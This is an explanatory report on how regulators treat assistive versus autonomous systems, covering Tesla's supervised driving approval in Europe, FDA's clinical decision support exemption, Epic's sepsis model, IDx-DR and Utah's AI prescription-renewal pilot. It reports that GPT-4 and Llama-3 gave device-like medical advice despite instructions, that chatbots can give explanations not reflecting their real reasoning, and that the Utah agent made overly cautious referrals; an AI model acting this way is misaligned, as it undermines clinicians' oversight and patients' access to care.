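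UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers *driver control assistance systems*, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It sets conditions for the kind of Level 2 product that an American company can sell without prior approval.

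| | Regulation 171: assistance | Regulation 157: automated lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The person, throughout | The system, while active |
| What the person must do | Watch the road and be ready to intervene | Be available to take over when asked |
| What the car must check | That the driver is still engaged | That someone is in the seat, belted and able to respond |
| If the person doesn't respond | Stronger warnings, then an attempt to stop safely | A controlled stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request |
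| What the maker must also do | Explain the system's limits and the driver's role, and monitor and report on its safety in use | Fit a recorder that shows when the system was driving |

The requirements in the left-hand column address several of the failures that NHTSA found in Autopilot. Under Regulation 171, a system must detect when the driver stops paying attention, and a warning in the owner's manual isn't enough. The maker must also explain the system's limits in its other material for customers and keep collecting safety data after the sale. These requirements matter in practice because most of the systems that IIHS rated did poorly on similar safeguards.

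Approval under Regulation 157 would not make a car self-driving in British law. The commissions separated approval from authorisation, so an approved car may go on sale, but its driver must keep watching until the government authorises the car as self-driving. A supervised system needs only approval. The driver remains responsible afterwards, and the regulator has to judge in advance whether drivers will supervise the system, which is hard to establish by testing the car.

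### Tesla's system in the European Union

In April 2026 the Netherlands gave preliminary approval to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Dutch authorities then asked for EU-wide approval. These steps match Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, which allows exemptions for new technology that existing rules don't accommodate. The maker has to show that its system is at least as safe as those rules require. One country can then grant a provisional approval that is valid on its own territory, and other countries can choose to accept it. The European Commission decides for the whole EU after a vote by the member states.

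This kind of exemption suits a system that goes beyond the assistance rules but that its maker doesn't present as automated driving. Regulation 171 developed from features that mostly kept a car in its lane on major roads. Tesla's system also drives through towns with the driver's hands off the wheel.

Shahan (2026), in *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*, reports that Lithuania, Estonia and Denmark accepted the Dutch approval and that the transport minister of Flanders signed an approval for Belgium in June. Tesla still had to pass some tests in Belgium before it could release the software to customers. By December, nearly a dozen countries, most of them small, had followed the Netherlands.

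The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, objected early. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that an "unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads on the basis of one national approval. That committee, the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, is made up of member states' representatives. ETSC's concern about secrecy is reasonable, because outsiders can't easily check a safety case that only officials have seen. But the committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting, and governments used the time to demand changes rather than simply follow the Dutch.

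France was among the most vocal critics, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). It first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, citing speed and driver monitoring, and in September it announced its own tests. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened the monitoring and cut the margin by which the car may exceed the posted speed limit from 50% to 10%.

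Any setting that permits speeding would count against a British self-driving car, which must have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. In a supervised car, the company can offer the setting because the driver will get the fine.

Tesla also renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" when it was legal in seven EU countries, according to AUTO BILD's *Warum benennt Tesla den Fahrassistenten um?*. The new name contains none of the eight terms that Britain will restrict. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) suggests that the new name and a newer version of Regulation 171 could help with approval in both the EU and the United Kingdom. In Europe, unlike in California, Tesla had to change the car's behaviour as well as the name, because governments could withhold permission to sell until they were satisfied.

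*Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla's system needs further safety changes before it can be approved across the EU. On 25 November the Commission said that the committee would next meet on 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The draft agenda, for the first time, mentions a possible vote. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, still describes a vote on that date as only possible.

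Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Small countries help meet the first requirement but add little to the second, so France's announcement on 4 December that it would vote in favour was a considerable gain for Tesla. The French transport ministry has asked the company to monitor the system's use in France more closely and respond promptly to drivers' feedback. If the member states reject the system, the Dutch approval and all those that followed it will become invalid, according to Claims Journal.

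## Clinical decision support: the American exemption for software that advises clinicians

The European Union reviews supervised driving systems before carmakers can sell them. American law, by contrast, lets companies sell some medical software without any review, as long as the clinician who uses it can check its advice. Software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care is usually called *clinical decision support*. Its output ranges from drug allergy warnings to ranked lists of cancer treatments.

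### What device status requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Before selling a moderate-risk device, the maker usually has to show the FDA that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The maker must also register with the agency, label the product accurately, follow quality rules and report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused.

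Bayesian Health went through this process for software that flags hospital patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency received the application on 6 March 2025 and cleared the product on 30 April 2026, almost 14 months later. According to the founder's account in MedCity News (2026), the company spent years working with FDA to settle on reliable definitions of sepsis, test the model in different hospitals and patient groups, and assess risks such as missed cases and staff who tire of alerts. A company whose software falls outside the definition of a device can skip both this work and the FDA review.

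Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The Act removed five kinds of software from the definition, including hospital billing systems, wellness apps, electronic patient records and decision support that meets four criteria. The statute, as reproduced on govinfo, applies the exemption to each function separately, so one product can contain both exempt and regulated functions. FDA may not regulate the exempt function, but it may consider how that function affects the regulated one.

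### The four criteria

The FDA explains its current interpretation of the exemption's four criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document with dozens of examples. Software must meet all four to be exempt.

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Uses a single blood glucose result from a laboratory | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
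| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Summarises a radiologist's findings using clinical guidelines | Does the same using information that nobody can verify |
| 3. Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
| 4. Enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently | Ranks cancer drugs and provides the studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without providing the full studies |

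The first criterion concerns the software's inputs. It keeps programs that read scans under regulation even if a doctor makes every decision. For measurements, whether software meets the criterion depends largely on how often they are taken. FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, so software that analyzes them fails. Its example of a program that uses daily readings to predict heart failure admissions meets this criterion but fails on other grounds. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous sampling.

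The second criterion requires that "well-understood and accepted sources" support the information's relevance to patient care. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), applies this criterion to the radiology summary in the table. The program fails if it bases a diagnosis on sources that nobody can verify, even though its task hasn't changed.

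The third criterion comes closest to the usual line between assistance and autonomy. Software may inform a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. A program that wrote and sent a prescription by itself would presumably fail this criterion, because it would do more than recommend. Software that advises patients or their carers also fails, however simple the advice, so the exemption depends partly on whether the user is a licensed professional.

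*How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* draws a similar line for AI agents in cancer care. In the paper's view, an agent that drafts text for a doctor to sign is assistive, but one that writes data into the patient's record or proposes orders that the hospital's system can execute looks like a medical device. This is stricter than the FDA's examples in one respect, since the agency accepts software that offers a clinician standard sets of orders to choose from.

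### Whether the clinician can check the advice

The fourth criterion requires the maker to intend that a professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and won't "rely primarily" on it. The two ranking programs in the table show how much this requirement adds to the other three. Both use a patient's diagnosis and demographics to rank authorised treatments by their results in a database of clinical studies, and both leave the choice to a clinician with the time and training to assess the evidence.

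The cancer program gives the clinician the full study reports, summarises the strength of each, and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches. FDA exempts the cancer program and regulates the depression program. Neither acts on the patient, so a scope rule based only on whether software acts would put them in the same category.

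FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also warn of missing or unexpected patient data. Extensive training data doesn't make up for poor disclosure. For example, FDA describes a program that learned from 100,000 cases at ten sites and suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program is a device because the clinician can't tell which variables mattered most or whether the cases resemble the clinic's own patients.

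The same criterion would distinguish two versions of the refund agent that both wait for a clerk. If the draft contains only an amount, the clerk has to trust it or redo the work. If it shows the order, the relevant clause of the returns policy and the calculation, the clerk can find a mistake in seconds.

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendation before acting. The drivers whose Teslas pulled away against a red light had a similar problem, but J3016 does not require a Level 2 system to leave its driver enough time to correct it.

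The criterion's weakness is that it concerns what the maker intends and enables, not what clinicians do. A doctor may have every study one click away and never open one. FDA says developers may in some cases need to test whether their design meets the criterion, but a maker can conclude that its software is exempt without showing the agency the results.

Language models make the criterion harder to apply. A chatbot can write convincing reasons that don't reflect how it produced its answer, so a clinician who checks them may not be checking the answer's real basis. Covington, a law firm that advises device makers, points out that the FDA doesn't explain how AI products could meet the criteria. The guidance mentions AI just once, in a list of methods that a maker might describe to users.

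### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

The FDA published draft guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. The 2019 draft proposed not enforcing its requirements for some low-risk devices, but the final version dropped that category, according to National Law Review. On 6 January 2026 the agency issued a revision without first asking for public comment. It reissued the document on 29 January to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion.

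Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the two final versions in detail.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still fails the third criterion, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Makes the software a device | FDA leaves some examples alone on the same basis |
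| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third criterion | Fail the fourth |
| Automation bias | A concern under the third criterion | A concern under the fourth |
| Explaining the software | Detailed disclosures | A summary suited to the user, with more detail available |

Moving time-critical decisions and automation bias to the fourth criterion makes little practical difference, because software that fails any criterion is a device. The changes for single recommendations and risk scores matter more. A program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can now be sold without review. If it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA still regulates it. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency doesn't say where the line falls between these two cases.

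FDA also does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate, as both Covington and National Law Review observe. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, although doctors often have several reasonable antibiotics to choose from.

Congress wrote the four criteria into law, but they don't mention single recommendations, risk scores or a 24-hour limit. Those come from FDA's interpretation, which is not law and which the agency describes as nonbinding, and a court could read the statute differently.

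FDA calls its decision not to enforce the rules *enforcement discretion*, and it gives a company less security than the exemption does. The software is still legally a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially "non-device", but under FDA's text it fails the third criterion. A company can sell the product either way, but as Gonzalez and Newberger point out, FDA can withdraw its discretion whenever it sees a need, while only Congress can repeal the exemption.

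The statute also lets the government bring exempt decision support back under regulation. To do so, the Department of Health and Human Services must first find that using the software is reasonably likely to have "serious adverse health consequences", publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. It must consider how severe the harm could be and whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the software's advice.

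### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100, and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an area under the curve of 0.63, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and guessing would score 0.5.

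According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of the hospital stays. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but considered its definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision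 Support* combined three studies and arrived at 0.65.

The FDA had not authorised any AI tool for sepsis when the Michigan study appeared. MedTech Dive reports that the first authorised tool was Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, and that hospitals were already using others without FDA review. According to MedCity News, companies had often deployed these unreviewed tools as general decision support.

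Under the current guidance, software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician is a device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. FDA names no products, but the description fits Epic's model. In 2018, though, the agency had published only a draft, so a company that treated a sepsis alert as exempt wasn't defying settled policy.

A review before sale might have exposed the problems. Bayesian's founder says the company had to address the definition of sepsis, performance in different hospitals and the risk of missed cases, areas where Epic's first model did badly.

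Epic (2021) cited an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotic treatment and better outcomes without increasing harmful treatment. An inaccurate alert can still help if it prompts staff to look at a sick patient sooner, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the model helped or harmed patients overall.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. It beat the first version in all four, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another system's threshold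 could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution test the model on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Language models that gave device-like advice

Unlike a sepsis model, which produces one kind of output that a regulator can classify, a general-purpose language model will answer almost any question, so its maker can't easily confine it to the exempt kinds of advice. Gary Weissman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and two colleagues tested this in a study published in March 2025, which he discusses in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute.

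The researchers gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 written cases and asked for advice as a clinician might, then asked for more as the patient's condition changed. They told the models to give only advice that wouldn't count as a device function, and provided one or several examples of acceptable answers based on FDA's guidance. They repeated every combination five times because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

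Both models still gave device-like advice in many clinical settings, most often in emergencies. In a case of probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. They also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested inserting an intravenous line, which requires training.

In the study, instructions and examples didn't reliably keep the two models within the exemption. The study classified the models' advice but didn't measure whether it would have helped patients. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The FDA now tolerates some single recommendations that it treated as device functions at the time of the study, but its position on emergencies hasn't changed.

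Newer chatbots have moved closer to medical care. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their health records and helps them understand test results and prepare for appointments. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee family doctors in Germany said they typically worked out their own diagnosis before using a language model to check it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." A doctor who works in that order has an independent basis for judging the advice. But these are self-reports, and people often misjudge how much a suggestion has influenced them.

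Weissman suggests several ways to regulate these models. Developers could constrain them more tightly, as they already do to prevent dangerous or copyright-infringing answers. The FDA could create a form of authorisation for decision support that isn't tied to one disease, though he doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across so many uses. The agency could also set different rules for clinicians and bystanders. Someone whose relative has overdosed on opioids may benefit from being told at once to give naloxone, even though urgent advice to a layperson is furthest from what the exemption allows.

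### How makers stay outside device regulation

The 2022 guidance gave developers a reason to offer several options instead of one. As Covington describes it, developers seemed to need a list of options for every situation, even if only one was clinically appropriate. A list can help a doctor who might have overlooked an alternative. But a developer could also add weak options to a good answer to qualify for the exemption, and the doctor would have to rule them out. The 2026 revision removes much of this incentive.

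Makers of wellness products face a similar choice of wording under another exemption in the Cures Act. FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wearable device estimates blood pressure. The agency argued that such an estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker says about wellness. In January 2026 it reversed this approach, and a company may now offer non-invasive blood pressure estimates as a wellness feature if it intends them only for that purpose, makes no medical claims and meets some other conditions.

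Under one of those conditions, the product may suggest that someone see a health professional, but it may not describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, since they won't know why they should go. A company that words its message this way is following FDA's condition, not gaming the classification. Still, the user of a lightly regulated product gets a less informative warning.

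Gonzalez and Newberger also describe how self-classification can be unfair. Large technology companies had long sold heart rate monitors and similar features without regulation. When smaller, more cautious companies asked FDA about comparable products, the agency told them that these were devices, so a company could do better by not asking.

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, it described the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Because its users are patients, the product can't use the decision-support exemption, so its status as a medical device depends on whether it has a medical purpose. In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an opinion piece for the Petrie-Flom Center, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that it does. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its advertising, its design, and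 the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. Martin and Peile argue that OpenAI knows people ask its chatbots about their health, and that the lack of safeguards against seeking a diagnosis is part of the product's design.

They are right that a disclaimer alone can't settle the matter, since any company could then avoid regulation with one sentence. Their argument is weaker where it treats missing safeguards as proof of intent, because a company can foresee a use without intending it. The product's responses when users describe symptoms would be better evidence. If it routinely names a likely disease and a treatment, OpenAI's disclaimer is inaccurate.

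The same comparison helps separate compliance from gaming in software for clinicians. A developer that adds the studies behind a ranking makes wrong recommendations easier to catch, even if it did so only to avoid review. But if a developer removes the words "next 24 hours" from its heart-risk score and hospitals still use the score to decide whom to treat tonight, the risk to patients stays the same.

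### The case for the exemption

Much of the exempt software does simple things, such as reminding doctors about cancer screening, pointing out duplicate tests or warning that two drugs interact. Reviewing every such program would take FDA staff away from riskier products and delay useful ones, possibly for as long as Bayesian's 14 months. The clinician can also examine the patient, ask questions and notice things that aren't in the record. Makers must explain their software's recommendations to qualify, so the exemption encourages a feature that helps clinicians find errors.

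Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. Covington reports that the agency seemed to rely heavily on the plural "recommendations" when it insisted that software give a list rather than a single recommendation. The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

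Cooley also objects to FDA's reliance on automation bias. The agency argues that this bias is stronger when people must act urgently, but it cites only one paper, from a 2004 aerospace conference. Doctors make urgent decisions throughout their careers. Weissman, who wants better oversight of these tools, likewise says that several of the guidance's assumptions lack good evidence, including that clinicians can't adequately review advice in an emergency. The record of Autopilot drivers supports a general concern about supervision, but it can't be used to estimate how often a doctor accepts a wrong drug from a ranked list.

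Gonzalez and Newberger agree that FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether the revision puts innovation ahead of patient safety, because a risk score that nobody has properly validated can mislead a doctor.

FDA will struggle to find out whether that happens. American regulators learned about many Autopilot crashes because carmakers had to report them even for Level 2 systems. Makers of exempt decision support don't have to send FDA injury reports. The evidence about Epic's first model came from researchers who chose to study the alerts in their own hospital. The government can bring exempt software back under regulation only if it publishes evidence of likely serious harm, and the exemption removes one of the main ways of collecting that evidence.

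## Diagnostic devices: assistive, triage and autonomous products

Software that reads medical scans doesn't qualify for the exemption for advisory software, even if a doctor checks every result. The law regulates both assistive and autonomous diagnostic products, but requires different amounts of evidence from their makers.

### The international framework

*Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, proposed a common way to sort medical software. The categories depend on how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's output is to the decision about care. Output *informs* care if it won't trigger action soon. It *drives* care if it guides the next test or treatment, and triage (sorting patients by urgency) falls in this category. Output is used to *treat or diagnose* if it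 leads to immediate or near-term action.

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest potential impact. It includes software that analyses a brain scan to tell whether a clot or a bleed caused a stroke, because doctors must choose the right treatment quickly. It also includes software that identifies whether a skin lesion is malignant. A program that photographs a lesion and tracks its growth to help a clinician make the diagnosis is in Category III.

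The categories follow potential harm much more closely than the driving levels do. They don't measure autonomy directly, so the stroke program stays in Category IV even if a doctor reviews its output. IMDRF also lists users' reliance on the output and their ability to notice errors among the factors that affect safety, but neither changes the category. The category depends on the maker's own statement of intended use, so a maker can move its product one column to the right by describing it as triage instead of diagnosis.

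IMDRF didn't intend the framework to replace national classifications. A later document (IMDRF, 2025) builds on it with a longer list of software features and their risks.

The FDA had adopted related international guidance on clinical evidence, *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017), which asked makers to show that the software's output had a valid link to the patient's condition, that the software calculated it correctly, and that it worked for the intended patients. The agency withdrew the guidance on 7 January 2026, a day after it revised its guidance on advisory software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). Makers of regulated devices still have to support their applications with evidence, but they have lost a general explanation of how that evidence should relate to what the software does.

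### Detection, diagnosis and triage

The FDA divides much of the imaging software it regulates into product types by how the software helps the person reading the scan, and the evidence varies with the type.

| Product type | What the software does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks places on an image that the reader might miss | Readers perform better with the software |
| Diagnosis | Assesses a finding, for example how likely it is to be cancer | Readers perform better with the software |
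| Triage | Moves suspected urgent cases up the queue or alerts a specialist | The software is accurate enough to speed up review of urgent cases |

Makers of detection and diagnosis software typically run a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same stored images with and without the software. Triage software needs less evidence about the doctor's accuracy because a radiologist is supposed to read every scan in full anyway. If the software misses a case, the scan keeps its normal place in the queue.

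In February 2018 the FDA authorised Viz.ai's software for finding suspected blockages in large blood vessels of the brain and alerting a stroke specialist. The company had tested it on 300 stored scans. In April 2022 the agency wrote to healthcare providers about this type of software. It warned that they might not know that the software was only for prioritising scans, and that some products didn't examine every vessel where a blockage could occur. Doctors who relied on these products for diagnosis could miss a stroke.

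A radiologist who assumes a scan is normal because a triage tool raised no alert is using the tool as a detector. The maker may have described the product accurately, but its evidence does not cover this use. The risk is greatest for scans without an alert, since an alert at least brings a specialist to look.

### IDx-DR: evidence for a machine that reads alone

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. The IDx-DR software lets a general medical practice screen them during an ordinary visit. A staff member photographs the retinas, and the software checks image quality and reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

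*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with the eye disease, at ten primary care sites. Existing staff operated the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers separately took more detailed images, which a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded to provide the reference diagnosis. The researchers could fully analyse results for 819 of the participants.

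| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

The system's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it identified, was 87.2% after statistical adjustment. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it cleared, was 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. The system detected all 16 cases of the most advanced form of the disease but missed three of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

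Another 40 people had no complete reference diagnosis. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is below the 85% target but still high enough under the trial's rules to rule out inferior performance.

The device's sensitivity was much lower in ordinary clinics than in the laboratory. An almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset, where the images were better and the reference diagnosis came from the same photographs. A maker that relied on that figure would have told doctors to expect about 3 missed cases in every 100 instead of 13. Michael Abràmoff, the lead author, founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but the independent reference diagnosis limited how much the company's interests could affect the result.

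The FDA authorised the system for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of the eye disease. The software looks only for that disease. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system gave six of them a negative result. An eye specialist might have noticed the enlargement. Abràmoff and colleagues present these findings only as observations, because the trial wasn't designed to measure performance on other conditions.

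For diagnostic devices, "autonomous" has a fairly narrow meaning. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that the software reads the images without a physician's review to find patients who need a specialist, but doesn't give the final diagnosis. The specialist can correct a false alarm, but nobody reviews a negative result at the time, so a wrongly cleared patient is missed in the same way as a customer for whom the refund agent drafts nothing.

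This also makes the international category uncertain. IMDRF puts screening for a disease under "diagnose" and identifying early signs of one under "drive". If diabetic eye disease counts as a serious condition, IDx-DR could be in Category III or Category II, depending on how the maker describes it.

IDx-DR's maker accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an "exceptional arrangement". The company gives up the defence that a clinician should have caught the error. This suits the product because a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph has no realistic way to check the result.

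Later products have also gone through trials in patients. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies of a rival system, with over 1,200 patients in total. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another study, which IDx-DR's maker ran at eight primary care practices for a version with a cheaper handheld camera. The FDA advised on the study's design.

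### When the second reader defers

Makers of older detection software for mammograms often described it as a "second reader". The radiologist was supposed to examine the image and form an opinion before looking at the software's marks. The description is accurate only if radiologists work in that order and keep using their own judgement.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared mammogram readings by 271 American radiologists. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with detection software and 87.3% without it. The study observed ordinary practice, so differences between patients or clinics may have affected the figures, but it found no sign of the benefit that a second reader should provide.

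In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested deference more directly. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
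|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Unlike drivers who miss a stopped truck, the radiologists were examining the images as their main task. The exact percentages may not carry over to a hospital, where mistakes have consequences and a good product should err less often. But radiologists may also trust software more when it is rarely wrong.

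The experiment points to a weakness in reader studies. An average improvement can hide cases in which the software led a doctor away from the right answer. A maker could address this by separately reporting how often readers catch the software's errors. If readers rarely catch them, the patient is largely depending on the software's own accuracy, and the evidence for an assistive product should be closer to what IDx-DR had to provide.

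### Utah's prescription renewals

A state programme in Utah is now moving a medical agent from assistance to autonomy in stages. The state can temporarily waive its laws for companies that test new uses of AI, and in January 2026 the company Doctronic began using such a waiver to renew prescriptions. Its agent confirms the patient's identity, checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about the patient's health. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The programme covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes to treatment.

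In the first phase, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every renewal. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, said that in this phase "the AI is still doing all the work". The company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The shop made the same change to its refund agent.

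Accounts differ on when the full review ends. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says it covers the first 250 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says it covers the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The second rule would require far more evidence, because a good record with blood pressure drugs wouldn't let the agent renew antidepressants without full review. Seven months after the launch, the programme was still in its first phase.

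The state published results for the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The agent passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

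At these rates, every 1,000 requests would produce about 720 recommended renewals, about 22 of them supported by neither physician. In the later phases, most of those 22 would go to a pharmacy without a physician seeing them. They would not necessarily harm anyone, since a physician who asks for a laboratory result may later approve the drug. But the test is generous, because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approves it.

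The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged recommendations the agent had already made, relying on information the agent had gathered. If they deferred to it as the radiologists did, the agreement rate overstates how often they would have reached the same decision on their own. A stronger test would have independent physicians assess each patient before seeing the recommendation, as the Wisconsin centre graded eye images separately from IDx-DR. Utah has begun an independent review. The American College of Physicians argued in June that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently, and that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

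The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the programme, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme, which had started without their input. The state replied that physicians would review every recommendation in the first phase, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. That answers the board's concerns about the first phase but not about the later ones.

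Doctronic's executives consider its agent part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Most companies avoid device regulation by saying that their software only helps a professional, whereas Doctronic argues that its software does a professional's job. Accepting that argument would allow a more autonomous product to reach patients without the kind of trial that IDx-DR went through.

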